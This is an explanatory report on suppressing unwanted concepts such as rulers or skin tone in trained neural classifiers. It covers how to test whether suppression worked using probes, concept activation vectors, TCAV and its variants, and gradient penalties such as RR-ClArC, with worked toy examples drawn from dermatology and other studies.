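# Suppressing a concept in a trained classifier and testing whether the suppression worked

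## What does it mean to suppress a concept in a classifier?

Concept suppression is any training or editing that aims to stop a classifier from using, or even storing, a particular concept. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. This report covers classifiers that are neural networks, which learn to sort from labelled examples. A concept is a property that a person can name and recognise in examples, such as stripes, a patient's sex or the presence of a ruler. Developers suppress a concept when it helps a classifier match its training labels but is not a valid reason for the decision.

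The standard example comes from skin-cancer screening. Dermatologists photograph moles through a magnifying instrument called a dermatoscope, and some of the pictures include a ruler or a printed scale bar. In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) measured how such bars affect a melanoma classifier already on the market. They took pictures of 130 lesions (107 benign moles and 23 melanomas) and digitally added the scale bars of six manufacturers, one at a time. The classifier correctly cleared 87.9% of the benign moles in the plain pictures. This share, called the specificity, fell to between 0% and 43.9% with four of the six bars, where 0% means that the classifier labeled every benign mole a melanoma. The share of melanomas it caught did not change significantly.

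Surgical ink has a similar effect. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), another approved classifier's specificity fell from 84.1% to 45.8% when the same lesions had violet marker on the surrounding skin, and rose to 97.2% when the researchers cropped out the ink.

### How a ruler becomes evidence

Attia and Mukherjee (2026) point out in *CAMEO* that clinicians measure the lesions that worry them. A ruler in the picture is therefore correlated with malignancy for reasons unrelated to how the lesion looks. This is a spurious correlation, a link between concept and label that holds in the training data but is not a valid basis for the decision. Even a weak link can be learned. In a rough count of a widely used public collection of skin images, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, found some kind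 of measure in 13% of the cancerous pictures and 5% of the benign ones, and their networks learned the link. In the same collection, a coloured patch stuck to the skin is more strongly linked to benign lesions, appearing in about half of the benign pictures and none of the cancerous ones. Training favours whatever lowers the error on the training images, and relying on the patch is an easy way to lower it.

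*Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (2020) lists seven kinds of artifact that can supply this side information in skin-lesion pictures, including rulers, ink, hair, gel bubbles and dark corners. It also cites an earlier experiment in which networks performed strikingly well after training on pictures with a large black box over the lesion. Cropping out the artifacts does not always help. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) note that some artifacts, such as a slight brightness shift from a particular scanner, have no location in the image, and that others overlap the tissue a doctor needs to see.

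The problem persists in large pretrained models. *From What to How* (2025) describes a melanoma classifier built on a skin-lesion version of CLIP, a model pretrained on images paired with text. Changing the red colouring of the test images lowered the classifier's accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9% and raised its accuracy on other lesions from 68.1% to 82.8%.

### Reliability and fairness

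One reason to suppress a concept is to make the classifier more reliable on new data. A classifier that has learned to link rulers with a diagnosis will make errors at a clinic that puts a ruler in every picture. Rieger and colleagues showed an extreme case with handwritten digits. They gave each digit its own colour in training and inverted the colours at test time, and an ordinary network's accuracy dropped to 0.2%, far below the 10% expected from random guessing. Developers therefore compare accuracy on a clean test set, whose inputs lack the unwanted concept, with accuracy on a biased test set, whose inputs contain it.

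The other reason is fairness. The concept is then a trait such as sex, race or skin tone, and using it would be objectionable even if it improved accuracy. Attia and Mukherjee kept 150 lesions fixed, repainted the surrounding skin in six tones, and found that an ordinary classifier changed its diagnosis in 19.8% of the lesion-and-tone pairs. Such a classifier could give different diagnoses to two patients who differ only in skin tone.

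Suppressing a concept does not always make a classifier fairer. Rieger and colleagues trained networks on COMPAS, a set of records used to predict whether criminal defendants will reoffend, and counted how often a network flagged people who did not reoffend. The rate was 47% for black defendants and 22% for white ones. Hiding race from the network barely helped (44% and 23%), because other features, such as age, are distributed differently in the two groups. Training the network to give race *more* weight lowered both rates, to 39% and 20%. So a developer who wants equal error rates may not want suppression, and cannot assume that deleting the race column will equalize them.

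### Looking inside: representations, probes and concept vectors

A neural network computes in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The list that a chosen layer produces for an input is that layer's representation of the input. Cutting the network at that layer gives two parts:

$$f(x) = h(a(x))$$

Here $x$ is the input, the feature extractor $a$ computes the representation, and the head $h$ turns the representation into an answer. The tester chooses where to split the classifier into these two parts. Often one group publishes a pretrained feature extractor, and another trains a small head, called a downstream classifier, on top of it for its own task.

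To find a concept in the representation, a tester needs a concept dataset, which contains examples with and without the concept. For stripes, this could be a few dozen photographs of striped things and as many random photographs. The tester runs all the examples through the feature extractor and trains a small extra classifier, called a probe, to tell the two groups apart using only their representations. A linear probe has a flat decision boundary. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) took the vector perpendicular to this boundary as the direction of the concept and called it a concept activation vector (CAV).

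One linear classifier thus supplies two separate measurements. The probe's accuracy shows whether the concept is present in the representation. The CAV makes it possible to nudge a representation slightly towards "more striped" and see how fast the head's output changes, which is the head's sensitivity to the concept. (TCAV, the test that Kim and colleagues built on this, reports the share of inputs for which the sensitivity is positive.)

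### Encoded is not the same as used

A representation encodes a concept if a probe can predict the concept from it. A classifier uses a concept if changing the concept changes the output. Experiments on language models in 2020 showed that a model can encode a concept without using it.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained linear probes to detect six grammatical and semantic properties in the representations of BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They then removed each property until linear probes could no longer detect it, and checked whether BERT's word prediction got worse. A probe could tell whether a word begins a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always giving the most common answer. Removing that information barely changed word-prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Detailed part-of-speech information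 was about as easy to probe, at 89.5%, but removing it cut word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%. Deleting the same number of random directions cut accuracy to 56.5%, so some of the fall came from the amount of material removed. The rest suggests that BERT uses this information to predict words. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not predict how much removing a property would reduce word-prediction accuracy.

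To explain the phrase result, Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in its earlier layers and no longer use them at the edited layer. A finding that a concept is "unused" therefore applies only to the part of the network after the edit.

A network can carry information that it does not need. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense could not help. Probes still recovered tense from the models' representations with roughly 80% accuracy, where chance was 50%, and did about equally well on models trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that the models started with. When the models started with random vectors instead, probe accuracy on tense fell to between 60% and 63%.

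A medical image classifier shows the same pattern. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021) plots the representations of a chest X-ray classifier. The patient's sex is clearly visible along the main axis of variation, and race along the third and fourth, but the classifier's final outputs show no obvious pattern by either. This suggests that the classifier encodes sex and race without using them, though a plot without a visible pattern is much weaker evidence than an intervention like the one on BERT. The distinction still needed defending in 2026, when *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* spent a section explaining why finding information encoded in a model is no evidence that the model uses it.

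### Three goals

"The classifier ignores rulers" can mean at least three things, and a method that achieves one of them may miss the others.

*Output invariance* means that the answer stays the same when the concept in the input changes. Put a ruler into the photograph, take it out again, and the diagnosis does not move. Gupta and Narayanan (2024), in *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement*, give a formula for the average version of this, the causal concept effect:

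$$\mathbb{E}[f(x \mid do(c=1))] - \mathbb{E}[f(x \mid do(c=0))]$$

This is the mean output with the concept switched on minus the mean output with it switched off, with everything else held equal. Invariance requires a value of zero, but zero does not prove invariance, because a ruler in the image can raise some scores and lower others so that the effects cancel out. Counting the diagnoses that change avoids this problem. After Attia and Mukherjee retrained their classifier on lesions with many repainted backgrounds, the share of diagnoses that changed fell from 19.8% to 5.4%.

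The edit is hard to make. Attia and Mukherjee had to separate lesion from skin automatically, and their outlines matched dermatologists' only moderately well. Editing a chest X-ray to change only the patient's sex is even harder, which is a large part of the appeal of working on the representation instead.

*Head insensitivity* means that the head's output does not change when the representation moves along the CAV. Testing it requires a concept dataset but no edited inputs. Some training methods encourage it directly by penalising the head's slope along the CAV.

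*Erasure*, the most demanding form of suppression, means that no predictor can recover the concept from the representation. In practice, the target is often linear guardedness, a weaker condition in which no *linear* predictor of the concept beats a constant guess.

### A classifier with two numbers

Suppose the representation of a skin photograph is two numbers, $(m, p)$. The first, $m$, is the strength of the evidence for melanoma in the lesion itself. The second, $p$, is 1 if the picture contains a ruler and 0 otherwise. Adding a ruler changes $p$ but not $m$, and the CAV for rulers is the direction $(0, 1)$. The classifier predicts melanoma when its score is above 1.

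With the head $m + 2p$, a harmless mole with $m = 0.3$ scores 0.3 without a ruler and 2.3 with one, so the classifier uses the concept. If we replace the head with $m$, the mole scores 0.3 either way. The classifier no longer uses the concept, but the representation still encodes it, and a probe can read it from $p$. Finally, if we change the feature extractor to output $(m, 0)$ for every picture, the representation no longer encodes the ruler.

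| Representation and head | Output invariance | Head insensitivity | Erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(m, p)$ with head $m + 2p$ | no | no | no |
| $(m, p)$ with head $m$ | yes | yes | no |
| $(m, 0)$ with head $m$ | yes | yes | yes, if $m$ gives no hint of $p$ |
| $(m, 0)$ with the old head $m + 2p$ | yes | no | yes, if $m$ gives no hint of $p$ |

The high measured sensitivity in the last row is correct, because the old head still has a slope of 2 along the old CAV. However, no photograph can move the representation in that direction.

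The condition on $m$ fails if, for example, rulers appear beside 13% of cancers and 5% of benign lesions. Strong evidence of melanoma is then also weak evidence of a ruler, so a forecaster who sees only $m$ can predict rulers better than a constant estimate can. Erasing the concept completely from such data would require degrading $m$ itself. Losing useful features along with the concept is called collateral damage.

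### Hidden or removed

Whether a concept is "hidden rather than removed" depends on the developer's goal. For a developer who wants output invariance, the head $m$ has removed the ruler's influence, even if a probe still detects the ruler in $p$. The influence would be hidden rather than removed if it remained but the test edits failed to trigger it. In Winkler and colleagues' experiment, two of the six scale bars caused no significant drop in specificity, so a tester who tried only those two would have passed a classifier that fails badly with the other four.

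Under head insensitivity, a concept can hide by reaching the output along a direction the CAV misses. Suppose the representation has a third number $q$ that also equals 1 whenever a ruler is present, the CAV points along $p$ alone, and the head is $m + 2q$. Moving along the CAV then doesn't change the head's output, but a ruler still adds 2 to every score.

Under erasure, even the idle $p$ counts as hidden. This is stricter than a single finished classifier needs, but it matters when others use the representation. Someone who trains a new head on $(m, p)$ with the same ruler-laden pictures can end up with $m + 2p$ again, which cannot happen with $(m, 0)$. A probe can also miss a concept that is still in the representation. Suppose two numbers in the representation are each $+1$ or $-1$, equally often, and have the same sign when there is a ruler and opposite signs when there is none. Logistic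 regression, a common linear probe, does no better than a constant guess on such data, while a probe that multiplies the two numbers detects the ruler every time.

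## How does TCAV measure a classifier's use of a concept?

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) estimates how often a small step towards a concept raises a classifier's score for a given class. Kim and colleagues designed it to work on trained networks without retraining them, and the concept need not be one of the labels the network learned. Their standard example is testing whether stripes matter to the class "zebra".

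### The procedure

The tester picks a layer and fits a CAV for stripes there, using photographs of striped things and random photographs. The concept dataset can be small. In one of Kim and colleagues' experiments, 30 search-engine images per concept were enough to show that arms mattered to a network's "dumbbell" class. In the formulas below, $v$ is the CAV scaled to length 1, and $a$ and $h$ are again the feature extractor and the head.

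For each photograph $x$ of a zebra, the tester computes the sensitivity, which is the slope of the zebra score in the direction of the CAV:

$$S_k(x)=\lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\frac{h_k(a(x)+\epsilon v)-h_k(a(x))}{\epsilon}=\nabla h_k(a(x))\cdot v$$

Here $h_k$ is the head's raw score for class $k$, and $\nabla h_k$ is its gradient, the list of slopes with respect to each number in the representation. The TCAV score is the share of the class's inputs $X_k$ with a positive slope:

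$$\mathrm{TCAV}_k=\frac{|\{x\in X_k : S_k(x)>0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

A score near 1 means that moving towards "striped" almost always raises the zebra score, and a score near 0 means that it almost never does. Testers take a score of 0.5 to mean that the concept has no consistent influence.

Any set of images yields a CAV, even a set with nothing in common, so a single high score may be meaningless. Kim and colleagues repeat the whole procedure, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random photographs each time. A two-sided t-test checks whether the average score differs from 0.5, with a stricter threshold (a Bonferroni correction) to allow for multiple tests. In one layer, the concept "dotted" scored high for zebras, but the test correctly rejected the result. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) uses a slightly different baseline. It compares the concept's scores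 with those of CAVs trained to separate random images from other random images.

When there are many runs, even a small effect can pass the test. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, then 500 runs give a standard error of about 0.009, so an average of 0.53 is significant.

### The caption experiment

To check TCAV against a known answer, Kim and colleagues built a training set of pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a one-word caption written at the bottom. They trained four networks, each with a different amount of noise in the captions. With no noise, every picture of a cab had the caption "cab". At a noise level of 30%, each caption had a 30% chance of being replaced with a random word. A network could learn to use the picture, the caption or both.

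"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" tested whether four networks trained on captioned pictures relied on the picture or the caption. It first measured each network's accuracy on pictures without captions, where a network that relied on captions should do badly. It then computed TCAV scores for the picture and for the caption, using caption examples in which all the other pixels were shuffled. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture, and the picture concept scored high. For cucumbers, networks trained with noisier captions did better without captions, and the picture concept scored higher for them.

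Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an answer, did much worse on the same networks. Fifty people used these maps to judge whether the picture or the caption mattered more. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were about as confident when wrong as when right.

This is good evidence that TCAV can rank two concepts, but it comes from only four small networks. The "known" answer is also approximate, because accuracy on images without captions doesn't measure how a caption affects a network's prediction when one is present. Checking suppression is harder than ranking because it requires determining whether a single concept matters at all.

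TCAV can also suggest which concept to suppress. Kim and colleagues applied it to a network that graded diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The network often graded mild cases as moderate, and aneurysms typical of more advanced disease had a fairly high TCAV score for the mild grade. The doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell the model to give these aneurysms less weight for that grade.

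### Sign without size

The score counts positive slopes and ignores how steep they are. This loses the most information when the head is linear, $h_k(a)=w\cdot a+b$. The gradient is then $w$ for every input, so the sensitivity is always $w\cdot v$, and either all inputs count as positive or none do. Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026) prove in *E-TCAV* that the TCAV score of such a head can only be 0 or 1. This case is common, since everything after the last averaging step is linear in the widely used ResNet, Inception and DenseNet image networks.

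Take the two-number skin classifier again, with melanoma evidence $m$, ruler indicator $p$ and CAV $(0,1)$.

| Head | Sensitivity to the ruler | TCAV score | Effect of adding a ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| $m+2p$ | 2 | 1.0 | +2 |
| $m+0.001p$ | 0.001 | 1.0 | +0.001 |
| $m$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $m-0.001p$ | −0.001 | 0 | −0.001 |

With the same decision threshold of 1, a ruler makes the first head call any harmless mole a melanoma. In the second head, a ruler changes the diagnosis only for lesions with $m$ between 0.999 and 1. Both heads have a TCAV score of 1.0. A developer who cut the ruler's weight by a factor of 2,000 would therefore see no improvement in the score, while a tiny change in the weight from 0.001 to −0.001 would move the score from 1.0 to 0.

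The third row is also odd, because a head that ignores the ruler gets 0, which normally means a consistently negative influence. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) point out in *α-TCAV* that the formula treats zero slopes the same as negative ones. In practice the estimated CAV is never exactly $(0,1)$, so the measured slope is slightly positive in some runs and slightly negative in others. Each run therefore scores 0 or 1, and the average over many runs is about 0.5.

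Heads with several layers have a milder version of the problem. Suppose 90 inputs have a sensitivity of 0.001 and 10 have a sensitivity of −5. The TCAV score is 0.9, although the average sensitivity is about −0.5.

The tester therefore has to report the size of the sensitivity beside the score. Kim and colleagues noted that one could use a measure that accounts for magnitude. However, the raw sensitivity depends on the scale of the activations. If a developer multiplies every activation by 10 and divides the head's weights by 10, the classifier gives the same answers but every sensitivity falls to a tenth. One remedy is to multiply the sensitivity by the average distance, along the CAV, between examples with and without the concept. The result estimates how far the concept moves the class score, and the tester can compare it with the margin by which the classifier usually decides.

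### Filter-CAVs and pattern-CAVs

The CAV often doesn't point toward the concept, because the direction that best separates two groups can differ from the direction that leads from one to the other. The explanation so far has assumed that it does.

A CAV made from a linear classifier's weights is a filter-CAV. One common recipe, ridge regression, predicts the concept label $t_i$ (1 with the concept, 0 without) from the representation $a_i$:

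$$\min_{v,b}\ \sum_i (t_i-v\cdot a_i-b)^2+\lambda\lVert v\rVert^2$$

The last term keeps the weights small. Most TCAV work uses a support vector machine (SVM), another linear classifier, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples of both groups. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, propose the reverse: predict the representation from the label. The solution is the pattern-CAV:

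$$v_{\text{pat}}=\frac{\operatorname{cov}(a,t)}{\operatorname{var}(t)}=\bar a_{\text{with}}-\bar a_{\text{without}}$$

With yes-or-no labels this is just the mean representation of the examples with the concept minus the mean of those without.

A two-dimensional example from the same work shows how the two come apart. The concept adds 1 to the first number of the representation and leaves the second alone, so the true direction is $(1,0)$. Each number has some independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$. There is also a distractor, a signal unrelated to the concept, which moves the representation back and forth along the direction $(\sin\tau,\cos\tau)$ with variance 1. Pahde and colleagues show that the weights which separate the groups with the least noise are proportional to

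$$\left(1,\ -\frac{\sin\tau\cos\tau}{\sigma^2+\cos^2\tau}\right)$$

With $\tau=45°$ and $\sigma^2=0.25$, the filter-CAV points along $(1,-0.67)$, about 34° away from the concept. This tilt helps separate the two groups. The distractor, which could be the brightness of the photograph, raises both numbers together, so subtracting two thirds of the second number from the first cancels much of its effect. The noise variance drops from 0.75 to 0.42, while the gap between the groups stays at 1. The pattern-CAV stays at $(1,0)$, apart from sampling error, because the distractor has the same average in both groups and cancels when one mean is subtracted from the other.

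If a head uses only the second number, with weight −1, adding the concept never changes its output. But its slope along the filter-CAV is positive, so the TCAV score is 1.0. The opposite error is also easy to construct. The head $2a_1+3a_2$ uses the concept, but its slope along $(1,-0.67)$ is zero.

The filter-CAV's direction also depends on the features' units. If the first number is on a scale 1,000 times larger, the concept's true effect on it is 1,000 times larger too, but an unpenalised logistic regression makes the corresponding weight 1,000 times smaller, because a small weight on a large number contributes the same amount to the output. The filter-CAV then points almost at right angles to the concept. Rescaling the features beforehand helps, but Pahde and colleagues note that people training CAVs commonly skip this step.

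In the pattern-CAV, the distractor cancels only if it is unrelated to the concept within the concept dataset. If the photographs with rulers are also brighter, for example, the difference in means includes brightness.

### How well each CAV matches the true direction

When a tester can add the concept to an image artificially, the resulting change in the representation gives the true direction. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023) did this in *From Hope to Safety* by stamping a time on everyday photographs, brightening X-rays of children's hands, and hiding a message in the least significant bits of skin-lesion pictures. They compared each CAV with the average change using cosine similarity, which is 100% for identical directions and 0% for perpendicular ones. On the image network VGG-16, pattern-CAVs (which they call signal-CAVs) scored above 90%, while CAVs from SVMs and from ridge, lasso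 and logistic regression all scored below 60%.

The comparison somewhat favours the pattern-CAV, because the reference direction is itself a difference between average representations. It's still the right reference for testing sensitivity, since it is the direction in which the representation moves when the artifact appears. Agreement with single images was lower for all the CAVs, partly because some insertions, such as a black timestamp on a dark background, barely changed the picture.

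Dreyer and colleagues also checked the CAVs visually, using heatmaps of the image regions that contribute to each one. For the three inserted artifacts, the heatmaps looked about equally good for every type of CAV, including the badly aligned ones, so a convincing heatmap is weak evidence that a CAV is well aligned.

Pahde and colleagues compared filter-CAVs and pattern-CAVs on all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16. The filter-CAVs separated examples with and without the concept more accurately, but the pattern-CAVs aligned better with the true direction. A probe's high accuracy therefore doesn't show that its CAV is well aligned with that direction.

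### How the choice changes TCAV scores

Pahde and colleagues tested both CAVs on a linear classifier built to be insensitive to the concept. The pattern-CAV gave a sensitivity of zero at every distractor angle. The filter-CAV gave a positive or negative sensitivity depending on the angle, so its TCAV score was arbitrary.

Another experiment used synthetic pictures of birds in which a single part, such as the wings or the beak, defined each of ten classes and all other parts were random. A network that classified these birds correctly had to use the defining part, so the TCAV score for that part should have been far from 0.5. With pattern-CAVs, the scores for VGG-16 and EfficientNet-B0 were as far from 0.5 as possible, while filter-CAVs understated the dependence. For some wing examples in VGG-16, noise in the filter-CAV outweighed the concept and turned the overall sensitivity negative. On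 a third network, ResNet-18, every type of CAV gave the maximum, so the choice of CAV doesn't always affect the score.

Aslam and colleagues found a more worrying case in photographs of celebrities. About 99% of the blond people in the collection wear no necktie, so a network trained to recognise blond hair is likely to treat a necktie as evidence of non-blond hair. At the last convolutional stage of Inception-v3, pattern-CAVs gave neckties a score of 1.0 for the non-blond class in every run. SVM-based CAVs gave an average of 0.533 with a standard deviation of 0.507, and the effect was not significant in the t-test. Everything after that stage is linear, so each run had to score 0 or 1. The average and standard deviation match 16 ones and 14 zeros in 30 runs. A tester who used the SVM and looked only at the average would have concluded that neckties had no consistent influence.

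### Layers, entangled concepts and image position

Nicolson and colleagues studied several problems that a better CAV formula does not solve. They used Elements, a synthetic dataset of coloured and textured shapes in which they controlled how each class depended on each concept.

A concept's TCAV score can indicate a positive influence in one layer and a negative influence in another. In one network, probes detected shapes with more than 93% accuracy in every layer, yet the concept "cross" had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" in one layer and a negative influence in the next. To measure how common this is, Nicolson and colleagues computed a consistency score that is 1 when all layers agree on the direction of the influence and 0 when they split evenly. The average consistency score was 0.84 on Elements and 0.87 on a ResNet-50 trained on everyday photographs, but 23% and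 14% of the individual consistency scores, respectively, were 0.5 or lower.

Some disagreement between layers is expected mathematically. Moving along a CAV in one layer can match moving along a CAV in a later layer, for every input, only if the layers between them compute the sum of a linear function and a periodic function whose period is exactly the first CAV. A trained network is very unlikely to do that, so CAVs from different layers test somewhat different versions of a concept.

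Concepts can also be entangled, so that one CAV represents several. In one version of Elements, the only red shapes were triangles, though triangles came in other colours too. The network's CAVs for "red" and "triangle" became more similar, and "red" got a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", which has nothing to do with colour. The network recognised all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, so it can't have needed red, though red could still have made a small contribution. A developer could waste effort suppressing "red", and because its CAV also points partly along "triangle", doing so could impair the network's recognition of triangles.

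A CAV can also encode where the concept appears in the image. Nicolson and colleagues trained one CAV on images with stripes on the left and another on images with stripes on the right. For the class "striped triangles on the left", the left CAV scored high, while the right CAV often did no better than random CAVs. Similarly, if all the rulers in a concept dataset lie along the bottom of their images, the CAV may represent "ruler at the bottom".

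### The choice of examples

A CAV depends as much on the examples without the concept as on the examples with it. Nicolson and colleagues built CAVs in a melanoma classifier for clinical features such as regular and irregular blood vessels. With random skin images as the contrast, the linear classifiers were only 50–65% accurate. With images that doctors had labelled as lacking the feature, accuracy rose to 60–75%, but the CAVs for regular and irregular vessels became more similar to each other than to almost anything else. They suspect this happened because the two CAVs shared contrast images, and they concluded that neither set of CAVs could give a meaningful TCAV score.

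Rulers were easier to detect in the same classifier, where CAVs for rulers and other likely confounders were about 80–90% accurate. The TCAV results were still inconclusive, because rulers had a positive influence on the malignant class in one layer and a negative influence in a later one. The CAVs in those two layers differed in accuracy by less than a percentage point, which left no basis for trusting one over the other.

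Even with a fixed layer and a fixed set of ruler pictures, the random photographs vary from run to run. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026) proves that the resulting variance of a CAV falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random examples, and confirms this on images, tables, text and image-text models. The variance of the sensitivity falls at the same rate, but in most of the paper's experiments the variance of the TCAV score levelled off as $N$ grew.

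They attribute this to borderline inputs, whose true sensitivity is at or near zero. More examples bring the estimated sensitivity closer to zero, but its sign remains random, and the TCAV score depends only on the sign. This is a particular problem for suppression. If a developer makes a linear head insensitive to rulers, every input becomes borderline, and each run gives a score of 0 or 1 roughly at random.

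Wenkmann and Garreau advise splitting a fixed number of random examples into many modest runs and averaging the scores, which reduces the variance of the score in proportion to the number of runs. If the goal is a stable CAV instead, they recommend computing a single difference of means over as many examples as possible.

### α-TCAV

Schnoor and colleagues replace the yes-or-no count with a gradual one. In α-TCAV, each input contributes

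$$\Phi(\alpha\,S_k(x))$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. An input with zero sensitivity now counts as 0.5. A very large $\alpha$ brings back the ordinary TCAV score, and a very small one pushes everything towards 0.5.

Their preferred setting is $\alpha=1/\tau$, where $\tau$ is the standard error in that input's sensitivity due to the random choice of examples. Under their statistical model, the input's contribution is then the probability that its true sensitivity is positive. With another setting, α-TCAV needs only a single CAV trained on all the examples to match the average that many separate runs would give, with no larger variance. Tests on bird photographs supported this. They conclude that splitting the examples is unnecessary with this smooth score. This doesn't contradict Wenkmann and Garreau,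 whose finding that splitting helps applies to the hard count.

α-TCAV fixes the coin flips but does not measure how much a concept matters. Return to the heads $m+2p$ and $m+0.001p$, and suppose that sampling error gives each of the CAV's two numbers a standard error of 0.01. The first head scores 1.0. The second has a sensitivity of 0.001 with a standard error of 0.01, so it scores $\Phi(0.1)$, or about 0.54, which looks like progress. But with 10,000 times as many examples, the standard error shrinks to 0.0001, and the second head scores $\Phi(10)$, which is 1.0 again. The score expresses confidence about the sign, and enough data makes even a negligible influence certain.

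The smoothing also does not correct a CAV that points in the wrong direction. In the bird experiments, some features were more common in certain species, so a CAV built from all the pictures partly reflected the species. When Schnoor and colleagues built a comparison CAV that gave each species equal weight, the share of inputs with positive sensitivity sometimes changed considerably.

### E-TCAV

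Aslam and colleagues address TCAV's computing time and the inconsistency of its scores across layers. Their method, E-TCAV, computes a pattern-CAV at the penultimate layer and uses the score there to approximate the scores at the last few layers. Only a linear step follows the penultimate layer, so a single multiplication $w\cdot v$ replaces the gradients for all the test inputs. In their timing tests, this cut the running time by 13% to 32%.

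Pattern-CAVs also made the scores steadier. For ResNet-50 on skin lesions, the average standard deviation fell from 0.268 with an SVM to 0.111 with pattern-CAVs. On a synthetic dataset of shapes, the scores were no steadier.

The stand-in works on some networks and fails on others. Aslam and colleagues measure agreement as 1 minus the average difference between two layers' scores. Agreement was mostly above 0.75 for the four layers before the penultimate one. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, it dropped to 0.66 two layers back and 0.35 four layers back, and they recommend SVMs for that dataset. For DenseNet-121 on the celebrity photographs, agreement between the penultimate layer and the one just before it was only 0.20. Repeating the test would not have exposed this conflict, because pattern-CAV scores barely varied between runs, with an average standard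 deviation of 0.003.

E-TCAV also works at the point in the network where the score can only be 0 or 1. The method computes the sensitivity there as the product $w\cdot v$ and keeps only its sign, so the size of the sensitivity is available without extra computation.

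## How is a classifier trained to ignore a concept?

The slope that TCAV measures can also be used as a training penalty. If the melanoma score rises when the representation moves along the ruler CAV, a developer can continue training with an extra loss term that grows with that slope. Earlier penalties of this kind, such as Right for the Right Reasons (2017), acted on individual pixels and needed a mask over the unwanted region of every image, so they don't help with a brightness shift across the whole image.

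### Penalising the slope

Dreyer and colleagues built the penalty into a method called RR-ClArC, short for Right Reason Class Artifact Compensation. The developer takes a trained network, computes a CAV for the unwanted concept, and fine-tunes the network (ten more passes through the data in their experiments) with this term added to the usual classification loss:

$$L_{RR}(x)=\big(\nabla h(a(x))\cdot v\big)^2$$

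The expression in brackets is the sensitivity from the TCAV formula. Squaring it penalizes positive and negative slopes equally. The weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty relative to the classification loss.

Take the two-number skin classifier again, with melanoma evidence $m$ and ruler indicator $p$. A head $m+wp$ has a penalty of $w^2$. Suppose that the classification loss alone would settle at $w=2$ and grows as $(w-2)^2$ on either side. Training then minimises

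$$(w-2)^2+\lambda w^2$$

and ends at $w=2/(1+\lambda)$. With $\lambda=1$ a ruler still adds 1 to the score, and with $\lambda=99$ it adds 0.02. The influence shrinks without ever reaching zero.

The slopes in real networks are small, and squaring them makes them smaller, so Dreyer and colleagues needed a $\lambda$ of $10^8$ or more on several datasets. As $\lambda$ increased, accuracy on the biased test set rose and then fell. A strong penalty also suppresses useful features if the CAV is slightly off or if the concept shares its direction with them. Pattern-CAVs gave the best corrections, as expected from their closer alignment with the true direction.

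A network with many classes has a separate slope for each. RR-ClArC combines them with a vector $u$ that holds one number per class:

$$L_{RR}(x)=\Big(\sum_k u_k S_k(x)\Big)^2$$

If every $u_k$ is set to 1, the penalty is zero for a concept that raises one class score by 2 and lowers another by 2. Dreyer and colleagues got better results by drawing each $u_k$ at random from $-1$ and $1$ for every example. The cross terms then cancel on average, and the expected penalty is the sum of the squared slopes, $\sum_k S_k(x)^2$, which is zero only if the concept affects none of the class scores.

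The developer can also set $u_k$ to 1 for a single class and 0 for the rest. Dreyer and colleagues tried this with training pictures of tench, a freshwater fish, half of which had a timestamp in the corner. The timestamp is irrelevant to recognising tench, but the shapes of digits help identify a digital clock. The researchers penalised the slope for "tench" alone and then checked the 20 classes whose scores rose most when they added a timestamp, including "digital clock". VGG-16 kept its accuracy on those classes, but its accuracy on them dropped when the researchers applied the penalty to all classes.

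RR-ClArC freezes every layer up to and including the one that supplied the CAV. If those layers kept changing, the concept's direction would drift and the penalty would act on an outdated CAV. Because they are frozen, these layers compute the same representation before and after the correction, so a probe that detected timestamps in it with 95% accuracy will still do so. The method aims to make the head insensitive to the concept while leaving the concept encoded, so a newly trained head can learn to use it again.

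Freezing also limits how much the network can relearn. Dreyer and colleagues took their CAVs from the last convolutional layer, which in ResNet-18 leaves little more than the final linear layer to adjust. They note that one could unfreeze the other layers later and train on clean data, and that it is still an open question how to choose the best layer.

### A cosine penalty and a teacher

Gupta, Saini and Narayanan (2023), in *Concept Distillation*, penalise an angle instead of a slope:

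$$L_C(x)=\big|\cos\big(\nabla L_{\text{task}}(a(x)),\,v\big)\big|$$

Here, the gradient is of the classification loss with respect to the representation. The penalty is zero when this gradient is perpendicular to the CAV. Using $1-L_C$ instead makes the network *more* sensitive to the concept, which is useful if the concept is a valid clue that the network underuses.

In a classifier with a single score, the gradient of the loss lies along the same line as the gradient of the score, so the two penalties are easy to compare on the skin classifier:

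| Head | Decision threshold | Squared slope | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| $m+2p$ | 1 | 4 | 0.89 |
| $0.5m+p$ | 0.5 | 1 | 0.89 |
| $10m+2p$ | 10 | 4 | 0.20 |

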